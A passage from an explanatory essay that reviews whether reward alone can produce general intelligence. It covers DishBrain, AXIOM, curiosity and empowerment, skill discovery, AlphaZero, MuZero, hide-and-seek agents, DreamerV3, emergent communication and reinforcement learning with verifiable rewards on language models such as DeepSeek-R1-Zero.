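The improvement was statistically clear. It was about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells, estimated by dividing the test statistics by the square root of the number of sessions. These estimates are rough because the 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures. The human cells also began below some of the controls, so part of their gain was catching up. The cultures never played very well. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, report an average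 of 69 rallies per session, or a miss about every 17 seconds, including the pauses. The cultures also didn't reliably retain what they had learned from one day to the next.

In a second experiment, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback. Cultures that got silence after a miss, instead of random pulses, did not improve significantly during a session, but they still ended up better than cultures for which the ball bounced back after a miss.

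This fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. The stimulation after a hit differed from the stimulation after a miss in rate, duration and voltage as well as predictability. Kagan and colleagues point out that rapid firing can strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit might have strengthened whatever connections had just moved the paddle to the right place. The NESS (2022), a science blog, similarly describes predictable stimulation as reinforcing random firings that happened to be in the correct direction. One result doesn't fit the surprise theory well. The researchers used the disorder (entropy) of the cells' activity as a stand-in for surprise, and it rose more after silence than after random pulses, even though the cells learned less from silence. The researchers call their results supportive but "not conclusive".

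Thirty researchers objected to the central claim that the cells showed intelligent and sentient behaviour (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*). Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentient" in a modest, technical sense. The original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions", which is far less than most readers would take it to mean.

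The University of Reading's *"Hydrogel brain" learns to play pong* (2024) describes an experiment in which a lump of gel with no neurons got better at Pong with practice. The researchers think that electrical stimulation moved charged particles around inside the gel, and that the particles' new positions worked as a memory. Cosmos' *Jelly plays Pong and gets better at with practice* reports a 10% improvement.

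Khajehnejad and colleagues also compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They gave each algorithm 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in one session, and only the cultures significantly increased their hits per rally. But 70 rallies is very little experience for an artificial network that starts with random weights. The comparison suggests that living neurons can adapt quickly, but it doesn't show whether avoiding surprise is the reason. The experimenters also made the feedback depend on hits and misses, as a reward would.

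### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025), by researchers at the company VERSES and several universities, tests active inference against reinforcement learning more directly. It describes an agent that learns simple video games from pixels. The agent first divides the picture into objects, then describes each object's motion as a series of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing, and adds a new pattern when no existing one fits. Every 500 frames it tries merging similar patterns, which helps it generalise. For example, if it has missed the ball at several points along the bottom of the screen, it can conclude that missing it anywhere along the bottom is bad. It chooses actions by predicting what would happen next and scoring the result on expected reward plus expected information gain.

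The researchers tested AXIOM on ten games they had designed, with 10,000 steps of play in each. They compared it with DreamerV3, a leading reinforcement learning agent that also learns a world model. The table shows the total reward collected during those steps, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows results for a version of AXIOM without the information-gain term.

| Game | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
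|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM's average was higher than DreamerV3's in seven games, equal in one and lower in two, although the researchers describe it as at least as good in every game. Some of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs, but in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt they are very large. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

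It is hard to credit this success to curiosity, because AXIOM did better in eight of the ten games without the information-gain term (last column). The totals cover only the first 10,000 steps, so they include any reward lost while exploring but not any later benefit. Even so, AXIOM more likely learns quickly because its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and occasionally collide. That assumption suits these games very well, since they consist of plain coloured shapes that behave this way. The researchers list the hand-built assumptions as a limitation, and haven't yet applied AXIOM to harder games such as Minecraft. AXIOM also receives the game's reward and tries to get more of it, so it isn't an example of learning without outside reward.

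### Curiosity and the noisy television

In reinforcement learning, curiosity usually means seeking surprise instead of avoiding it. The agent has a model $f$ that predicts the next situation from the present one and the chosen action, and its reward is the size of the error:

$$r_t = \| s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \|$$

As the model improves, familiar places stop being rewarding, and the agent moves on.

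In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, most of them video games, using prediction error as the only reward. Many of the agents made good progress without receiving the games' own rewards. One reason is that dying sends a player back to the start, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, so it gets little reward there. Curiosity therefore taught the agents to stay alive, but only because the games were designed this way. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew steadily longer. DishBrain was supposed to produce longer rallies through the opposite drive, to avoid surprise, so we can infer little about which drive a system has from its improvement at Pong.

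The standard problem with curiosity is noise. No model can predict the static on a television screen, so the prediction error stays high, and an agent rewarded for that error may watch the static forever. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, the agent learned the maze much more slowly.

Belikov describes two remedies. The first is to train a network to work out which action led from one observation to the next, and to measure surprise using only the features this network relies on. The agent then ignores static it can't affect, though it could still get stuck on a television with a remote control. The second is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error after the model updates. If the error for static stays at 10 after the update, the reward is 0. If the error for the contents of a new drawer falls from 4 to 1,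 the reward is 3.

Rewarding information gain doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to Belikov, an agent rewarded for learning about the present state of the world could throw a die forever, because each throw tells it which of six numbers came up. Rewarding it for learning how dice work would be better, since it would soon have nothing left to learn about them. But this would only postpone the problem in a world with a limited number of things to discover. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that a fixed simulator can provide only the experiences its designers made possible, and that a generally intelligent agent has to keep finding new sources of data.

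### Empowerment

An agent can also reward itself for having control. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action can affect what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next situation $S'$, or how much you would learn about one by seeing the other. Suppose a robot on a square grid can move up, down, left or right. In the middle, its four actions lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the actions leave it where it is, so it has only three possible outcomes and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will avoid corners and, more usefully, traps and damage to its motors.

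Empowerment depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In an example from Belikov, an agent makes two choices of 0 or 1 and then sees whether they differed. Neither choice alone has a visible effect, so one-step empowerment is zero. Together the two choices determine the result, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

Static doesn't attract this kind of agent, because the agent can't control it. Instead, the agent may get stuck on something it can control completely, such as a switch with many settings. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy". Two agents could get stuck on each other in the same way. If each responds predictably to the other's messages, each has a lot of control over the other's replies, even if the messages mean nothing.

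Belikov doubts that a better formula will solve this and suggests changing the agent's environment instead. People who love video games eventually stop playing because they get hungry. Similarly, if actions used up energy and tiredness made an agent's movements unreliable, its empowerment would fall, giving it a reason to look for food even without a reward for eating. He proposes testing this with simulated predators and prey, but hasn't yet run the experiment. His proposal resembles Gregor and Besse's world, where energy also limited what the networks could do, except that his agents would learn during their lives.

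### Discovering skills

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a way for an agent to build up a set of skills before it has a task. At the start of each episode, the program picks a skill number $z$ at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the number from the situations the agent gets into. The agent's reward is

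$$r = \log \phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $\phi(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the right number and $p(z)$ is the probability of guessing it blindly. With four skills, the agent gets a reward of 0 if the discriminator has no idea, and about 1.28 if it is 90% sure. The policy therefore learns to behave in a recognisably different way for each number. Simulated robots trained like this learned to walk and jump, and some of their skills solved standard tasks whose rewards they had never received.

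Recognisable skills needn't be useful, though. Belikov notes that a robot can satisfy the discriminator by waving its arms in distinct patterns. An agent that starts at the centre of a circle can move a short way in a different direction for each skill and never explore the rest of the circle.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved that methods of this kind can't learn the best policy for every possible reward. Here is an example of why. Suppose a robot has four policies, which divide its time between three rooms as follows:

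| Policy | Kitchen | Hall | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| D | 46% | 46% | 8% |

If the robot gets a reward of 1 for each minute outside the garden, D is the best policy, averaging 0.92 per minute against 0.90 for A and B. But someone who sees the robot in the kitchen can't easily tell whether it is following A or D, so a method that makes skills as recognisable as possible will leave out D and learn A, B and C, each of which favours a different room. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that such a method never needs more distinct skills than there are situations, while the number of policies that are best for some reward can be much larger.

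They also proved, more encouragingly, that the average of the skills is the starting point that gives the best worst-case performance when learning an unknown task, at least under a particular assumption about how hard it is to adapt. Skill discovery may therefore be more useful as preparation for learning from reward than as a replacement for it.

### Training before there is a task

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of preparation in *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. They let simulated walkers, four-legged robots and robot arms practise for up to two million steps with only intrinsic rewards. The agents then had 100,000 steps to learn each of twelve tasks from ordinary reward. Practice often helped, but none of the eight methods solved the whole benchmark, and the skill-discovery methods tended to do worse than those that rewarded surprise or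 variety. Longer practice didn't reliably improve results, whereas language models almost always get better when developers train them to predict more text.

Forward–backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, avoid the second stage of training altogether. The return of a policy depends on how often it visits each situation and on the reward there:

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_{s'} M(s, a, s')\, r(s')$$

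Here $M(s, a, s')$ is the expected number of future visits to $s'$ after action $a$ in situation $s$, with later visits counting for less. Learning $M$ requires no reward. If this discounted count for a policy is six for the kitchen and four for the hall, the policy is worth 6 when each kitchen visit earns a reward of 1, and 4 when each hall visit does instead.

A table of $M$ for every policy would be impossibly large, so the method learns two networks, $F$ and $B$, whose outputs multiply together to approximate it. It also learns a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers $z$. When someone supplies a new reward, the program goes through a sample of stored situations and computes

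$$z = \text{average of } r(s)\,B(s)$$

The agent uses the policy with that label for the new task. If the approximation of $M$ were perfect, this policy would be optimal for any reward. In practice $z$ has a limited length, so the method loses some of the finer distinctions between rewards.

The best-known example is Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025). Without further training, it can stand or crawl when given a reward for doing so, copy a recorded movement, or hold a given pose. It did better than earlier methods that trained without task rewards, though agents trained for a single task still generally scored higher.

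Meta Motivo is good evidence that an agent can do most of its learning before anyone chooses its goal. But it also learned from recordings of human movement, and its training favoured policies that moved like the people recorded. Without that guidance, it could have learned many useless ways of moving a simulated body. It also practised with random values of $z$, each corresponding to a possible reward, so we could also describe its training as reinforcement learning on an enormous number of made-up tasks.

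### Is a self-computed reward still a reward?

Singh, Lewis and colleagues argued in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that an animal's brain computes all its rewards, including those for food, and that these rewards evolved because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. Singh later co-wrote "Reward is enough".

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, simulated agents lived on a small grid with two boxes, and their fitness depended only on how much they ate. The researchers tried many reward functions to see which produced the fittest agents. When the boxes contained food only in the second half of an agent's life, the best reward function also rewarded opening boxes. The agents spent their early lives playing with empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when the food arrived. Singh and colleagues concluded that there is no sharp line between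 intrinsic and outside rewards, and that some are just more directly related to fitness than others.

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) took the opposite view in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* They trained an agent on a standard problem in which a car must first roll backwards to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The agent had no reward, only expectations about how it would move, and it acted to make those expectations come true. They argued that we don't need the idea of reward to explain behaviour like this. But the agent learned its expectations in a training environment that they designed to lead it to the goal. Since we can convert a reward into an expectation and back, this part of the disagreement is largely about words.

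Singh and colleagues' answer fits well with the claim that reward explains intelligence, because it gives curiosity a purpose. It gives less support to the claim that reward is the only learning signal an agent needs. A curious agent's policy may learn only from reward, but that reward comes from a second network, which learns by prediction. In many designs, the policy also uses what the second network has learned, so prediction produces some of the agent's abilities as well as its motivation.

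These agents are self-organising only in the weaker sense, because each has an objective. Belikov's most interesting proposal combines intrinsic reward with self-organisation in the stronger sense. He wants to build a network of many small agents, each with its own intrinsic reward, and see whether they divide up the work without any reward for the network as a whole. Each agent would learn from its own reward, but any organisation among them would form without a collective one.

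## What agents trained on reward without human data have learned

Researchers can test whether reward alone can produce general intelligence by training an agent from scratch, without human examples, and seeing what it learns. To interpret the result, we also need to know how much the designers supplied and whether anything besides reward adjusted the agent's weights.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it as follows:

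1. A neural network, which starts with random weights, receives a position. It outputs a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead by simulating many continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly, that have led to promising positions, or that it has seldom tried.
3. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi$. The program uses these to choose its move, and does the same for the other player.
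4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the network to bring $v$ closer to $z$ and $p$ closer to $\pi$, and the program plays more games with the updated network.

The loss is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

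Suppose a position has only two legal moves, and the network gives a bishop sacrifice a probability of 10% and a quiet move 90%. The search finds that the sacrifice wins the queen, and 60% of its simulations go through that move. The middle term is then 1.42. Training can lower it to 0.67 by raising the sacrifice's probability to 60%. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts from better probabilities, so it can look further ahead in the same time.

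The search also helps with blunders in won games, because it gives each position its own target, which can favour a different move from the one the program played.

The middle term of AlphaZero's loss is the same cross-entropy loss that language models use, but AlphaZero learns to predict the results of its own search instead of human moves. That search relies on values learned from wins and losses, so AlphaZero's training fits the claim that reward is the sole training signal.

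Silver, Hubert and colleagues tested the trained programs in 100-game matches. The chess and shogi opponents were world-champion programs, and the Go opponent was an earlier self-taught program that had trained for three days.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it had 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been very good at choosing which moves to consider. It also rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings.

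Roitblat pointed out that AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules, board representation and search method. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the method, but each game needed its own network, and the one trained on chess couldn't play shogi.

The rules let the program simulate any move perfectly, but nobody can write down such rules for a setting like a kitchen. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that plans without being given the rules. It converts what it observes into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and learns how to update that list for each move it considers. From the hidden state it predicts the reward, the value and the move that the search will favour. Training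 adjusts the model only to improve these three predictions, so the hidden state needn't record where the pieces are.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also set a new record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. When the researchers replaced its training method on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard one that uses no model, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

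MuZero supports the sole-signal claim better than the other systems in this section. It learned a useful model of its world without being trained to predict images. But the model only needs to contain what affects the reward. A kitchen robot trained this way would learn that dropping a plate reduces its reward, but it might not learn where the pieces end up, which it would need to know if someone later asked it to sweep the floor. MuZero also learned each game separately, and its best Atari results took 20 billion frames of experience.

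### Tools in a game of hide-and-seek

AlphaZero's reward directly measured the ability it learned, winning at chess. Silver later argued that abilities would also appear when the reward is for something else. For example, in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. Each hider got +1 per step when the whole team was out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. For the first 40% of each round, the seekers couldn't move and no agent received any reward. The agents learned to use the objects even though they got no reward for doing so.

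| Rounds played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| At first | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort |
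| Later | Hiders lock the spare boxes before building |

Competition can keep an agent from settling for a steady reward, as the pebble collector might. Once the hiders build forts, a seeker's old strategy stops working and the seeker has to find a new one. Baker and colleagues also trained agents by rewarding them instead for reaching situations they had seldom been in. These agents moved boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted as part of the situation, but much less when every detail counted.

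The agents had a good deal of help. They received the position, speed and size of each visible object, so they didn't need to learn to see, and they could grab or lock an object with a single action. They also needed 132 million rounds of practice to reach the fourth strategy in the standard version. A child who played a round every five minutes, ten hours a day, would take about 3,000 years to play that many.

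The researchers tested how well the skills transferred by retraining the agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three of the tasks, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and did better than both agents that started from scratch and agents trained to seek novelty. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, despite having built forts for millions of rounds. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the world, but that their skills were too entangled to reuse separately. They also expected no further strategies to appear in this world, so innovation there probably had a limit, as in Tierra.

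### Training on many games at once

Training on more tasks can give agents more transferable skills. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. Each player's goal is a formula that combines simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent". The agent receives the formula and a view of the world, and during training it earns a reward for every step on which the formula is true.

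After training on 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward in every test game that a person could solve. It could play versions of capture the flag, which it had not encountered in training. In an unfamiliar game, it would often move objects around until it recognised that it had reached its goal. This is a sensible general strategy, especially because the agent couldn't observe its reward directly. But earning some reward is a low standard, and the researchers describe the agent's behaviour as widely applicable rather than optimal for any one game.

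Reward wasn't enough to train these agents without a good choice of tasks. Stooke and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of games failed. Their system instead kept generating new games suited to the agents' current performance, and each generation of agents began by imitating the one before. None of this used human play, but people had to design the training process and the space of possible games.

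DeepMind's next agent of this kind was AdA, in 2023. It had several attempts at each new task and a memory that carried over between them. Training taught it to explore on early attempts and use what it found on later ones, so it could improve at a new task without any change to its weights. Reward had therefore taught it a way of learning as well as a set of skills. But the new tasks took place in the same kind of simulated world as its training, with familiar controls and physics.

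### Diamonds in Minecraft

Getting a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes a much longer chain of steps. A player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reported that DreamerV3 had learned to do this from scratch, without human examples or a designed sequence of training tasks. AXIOM's researchers used the same agent for comparison.

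DreamerV3 trains three networks at once:

1. The world model compresses each image into a short description. It learns to reconstruct the image from the description, and to predict the next description, the reward and whether the episode will continue.
2. The critic, a value function, learns to estimate the return.
3. The actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions with a high return.

The actor and critic train on sequences of about 15 steps that the world model generates. The actor's actions in the real game then provide new data for the world model.

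The designers gave the agent more help than "from scratch" might suggest. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), explains that the agent received a reward of +1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items in an episode, from a log to a diamond, so it was rewarded for the steps towards a diamond as well as the diamond itself. The agent also received a list of the items it was carrying, and could craft an item with a single action. The researchers made blocks break faster too, because an agent that acts partly at random would almost never hold down a button for the hundreds of steps otherwise needed to break one.

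All ten DreamerV3 training runs found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. But by the end of training, the agents got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Their average score was 9.1, out of a maximum of about 12. Three standard reinforcement learning agents, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, scored 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1, and none found a diamond. With the same settings, DreamerV3 also did well on over 150 other tasks, although it had to learn each task from scratch.

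Hafner and colleagues then tested which signals the world model needed. Its descriptions normally improve in response to errors in reconstructing images and in predicting reward and value. The researchers stopped the reward and value errors from changing the descriptions in one version of the agent, and stopped the reconstruction errors from doing so in another. The actor still learned from reward in both versions. Across 14 tasks, DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on reconstruction.

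One likely reason is that images provide much more to learn from than rewards do. Each image in Minecraft consists of 12,288 numbers, while the reward is nearly always 0. An agent that has never obtained iron has received no reward from which to learn what iron looks like, but it can learn to recognise iron ore by reconstructing images of caves.

Supporters of reward and supporters of prediction can both cite this result. Supporters of reward can point out that the agent's only goal was reward and it had no human data to imitate. It learned to predict images because this helped it choose better actions, which is the kind of indirect maximisation that "Reward is enough" allows. Supporters of prediction can reply that most of what the agent knew about Minecraft came from reconstructing images, and that it mainly learned from reward how to use that knowledge. Both accounts can be true. DreamerV3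 supports the looser conjecture, but it isn't an example of the sole-signal claim.

The result also counts somewhat against the sole-signal claim, because the agents that learned without reconstructing images didn't find a diamond in the same amount of experience. But they also differed from DreamerV3 in other ways, and 100 million steps is far fewer than the billions that the hide-and-seek agents needed. MuZero shows that a world model trained without reconstruction can work very well. Predicting images probably makes learning faster, but these results don't show that an agent trained on reward alone would never have found a diamond.

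The next version relies even more on prediction. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which first learns a world model from recordings of Minecraft play, then learns to imitate the recorded actions, and only then improves by reinforcement learning inside the world model. This is a practical way to build a better agent, but it no longer tests what an agent can learn without human data.

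### Can reward discover a better way to learn?

People chose DreamerV3's reconstruction loss, but perhaps a process that optimised only reward could find useful predictions by itself. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Reinforcement learning agents normally learn by a rule that people have written. The researchers replaced this rule with a neural network, the meta-network, which calculates each agent's loss from its rewards and predictions. They trained many agents with the same meta-network in different games, measured the agents' performance, and adjusted the meta-network so that agents using it would perform better.

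The agents also made extra predictions that had no specified meaning. After training, these contained information about large rewards ahead and about how varied the agent's own choices would soon be. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, matched or beat the best existing rules on several benchmarks, including games that were not used to discover it. A version developed in a wider range of environments did even better.

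So optimising reward can produce a new form of predictive learning as well as new behaviour. However, the predictions the researchers identified were closely related to reward and action, and DreamerV3 learns to predict far more. The discovery process also needed a large population of agents and a human-designed framework. It is more like evolution finding a good way for animals to learn than like one animal learning during its life.

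### Why a flexible agent must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, whether or not its designers intended it to. The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of situations, that the agent can fully observe its situation and eventually get from any situation to any other, and that the chance of an action leading to a particular result stays the same over time.

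A goal in the theorem is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as washing a pan, drying it and putting it away, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If so, we can use its choices to estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

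For example, suppose a wet plate slips 20% of the time when the kitchen robot picks it up, and $\delta$ is 0.1. If the robot can handle goals of up to 11 steps, the error is at most 0.19. This limit falls to 0.06 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps.

Suppose the robot can aim for either at most 15 slips or more than 15 on its next 100 wet plates, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot will choose "more than 15", but if we raise the number to 25, it will choose "at most 25". We can find the number at which its choice changes and infer that it expects about 20 slips, even if it has no explicit estimate of the probability.

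Goals that concern only the next step are an exception. To pick up one plate, the robot must choose the grip most likely to work, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that grip is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at such goals without having a world model.

The theorem holds however the agent was trained, so it doesn't favour prediction over reward. An agent that learned only from reward would also need a world model to reach this standard, and it might acquire one without being trained to predict what it sees. Richens and colleagues argue that developers now have less reason to avoid building explicit world models, since a general agent has to learn one anyway. This is a sensible engineering argument, but the theorem doesn't establish which training signal would produce the model fastest.

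An agent that maximises a single reward, such as the pebble collector, has only one goal, so it may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover worlds that the agent can only partly observe, such as any real kitchen. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

In an experiment with small random worlds of 20 situations and 5 actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The result may therefore apply to more agents than the proof covers.

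### Language

None of the agents described so far had to learn a language. Silver and colleagues expect language to emerge from reward because it helps agents achieve their goals. Researchers have tested a small part of this idea in emergent-communication experiments, in which agents have to invent signals to solve a task together. Usually one agent sees an object and sends a message, and another uses the message to pick that object out of a set.

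*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) gives agents something harder to communicate, a rule for changing coloured grids, such as rotating the grid and then swapping two colours. A speaker network receives a few examples of the rule and sends eight symbols, chosen from a set of 32 that initially have no meaning. A second network, the executor, receives only these symbols and a new grid, and has to apply the rule to that grid. The speaker's reward depends on whether the executor succeeds.

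Capone tested the networks on three-step rules that they hadn't met in training. An answer counted only if the whole grid was right.

| How the speaker learned | New rules applied correctly |
|---|---|
| Reward, with simple rules first | 15.8% |
| Reward, with all rules from the start | 2.3% |
| The same, plus a bonus for informative messages | 15.0% |
| Reward, also used to train the speaker's vision | 1.7% |
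| The executor's errors, passed back through the symbols | 19.1% |

Except in the fourth row, the speaker's vision came from separate self-supervised training. The executor always learned from the correct answers, not from reward. The best result for reward therefore also depended on self-supervised and supervised learning. When the speaker had to learn vision from reward too, it almost completely failed.

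The agents invented a working code. A new executor could learn it from the speaker's messages and then solve 11% to 12% of the new problems, compared with 0.4% when Capone shuffled the messages. But the code was very unlike a human language. In English, "rotate" means the same thing alone as it does in "rotate and then swap the colours". When the speaker described a two-step rule, the message contained the speaker's usual name for one of the steps only 4% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance.

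The speaker also had only about 50 usual messages for 239 kinds of rule, so most rules shared a message with others. Neither longer messages nor a larger alphabet helped. According to Capone's summary of earlier work, codes that agents learn from reward need not be built from reusable parts, and they carry little more information than the task requires.

When the speaker encountered all the rules from the start, it usually sent nearly the same message for every rule. The executor then has nothing to gain from reading the messages, and once it ignores them, the speaker can't earn more by varying them. Communication would help both agents, but neither can start it alone. This is a problem for the argument that an ability will appear because it increases reward. A richer world would give the agents more to communicate about, but it wouldn't necessarily lead them to start communicating.

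People can lose distinctions in a similar way. Capone reanalysed an experiment in which participants learned an artificial language from one another's attempts to use it. Within ten generations, the language shrank from 27 words to between two and five, unless the experimenters filtered out words with more than one meaning. So the collapse isn't unique to learning from reward. Human languages stay expressive because something counteracts this loss, such as the need to be understood when talking about many different things.

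Inventing a language may also be an unfairly hard test. Children learn language from people who already speak it, and Silver and Sutton count other people as part of an agent's experience. An agent could use reward to learn what instructions mean by trying different actions after each one, much as the XLand agent learned to follow its formulas. Learning to speak would be harder, because the agent would first have to produce something meaningful by chance.

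Reward can make a behaviour more common only if the model sometimes produces it, which is a problem even for models that already know a language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports an attempt to reward a language model for reasoning in Japanese. After about 15,000 training steps, the model still reasoned in English unless the task asked for Japanese. The paper concludes that the model needed additional pretraining on Japanese text first.

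R1-Zero, a language model known for learning to reason through reward, had already learned to predict human text, so it doesn't show that this problem can be avoided. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that reinforcement learning can go much further. To support the claim that reward alone can produce general intelligence, an agent would have to learn to hold a conversation because talking helped it achieve other goals, without ever being trained to predict or imitate what people say.

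## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained language model

A pretrained language model starts from a much better position than an agent that has to learn language from reward. It has learned to predict a vast number of worked solutions and computer programs, so some of its attempts at new problems are correct, and reinforcement learning can reward those attempts.

A pretrained language model is the obvious place to test whether reward can add abilities that the model didn't get from prediction, or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

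### Training on verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program on test cases. A popular way to train on it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
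2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It changes the weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

The size of the change depends on the answer's advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

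where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is their standard deviation. This is the REINFORCE update with the group average as its baseline. Working versions also limit how far a single update can go, and many penalise the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
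|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A single right answer in a group has a large effect. But if the answers are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 answers will contain a right one.

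All the tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so when an answer ends correctly despite a mistaken step, training makes that step more likely too.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example of this training is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The developers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate chosen examples. Instead, they prompted it to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and rewarded it only for answering correctly and keeping to this layout. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

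Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the developers took the most common of several answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%.

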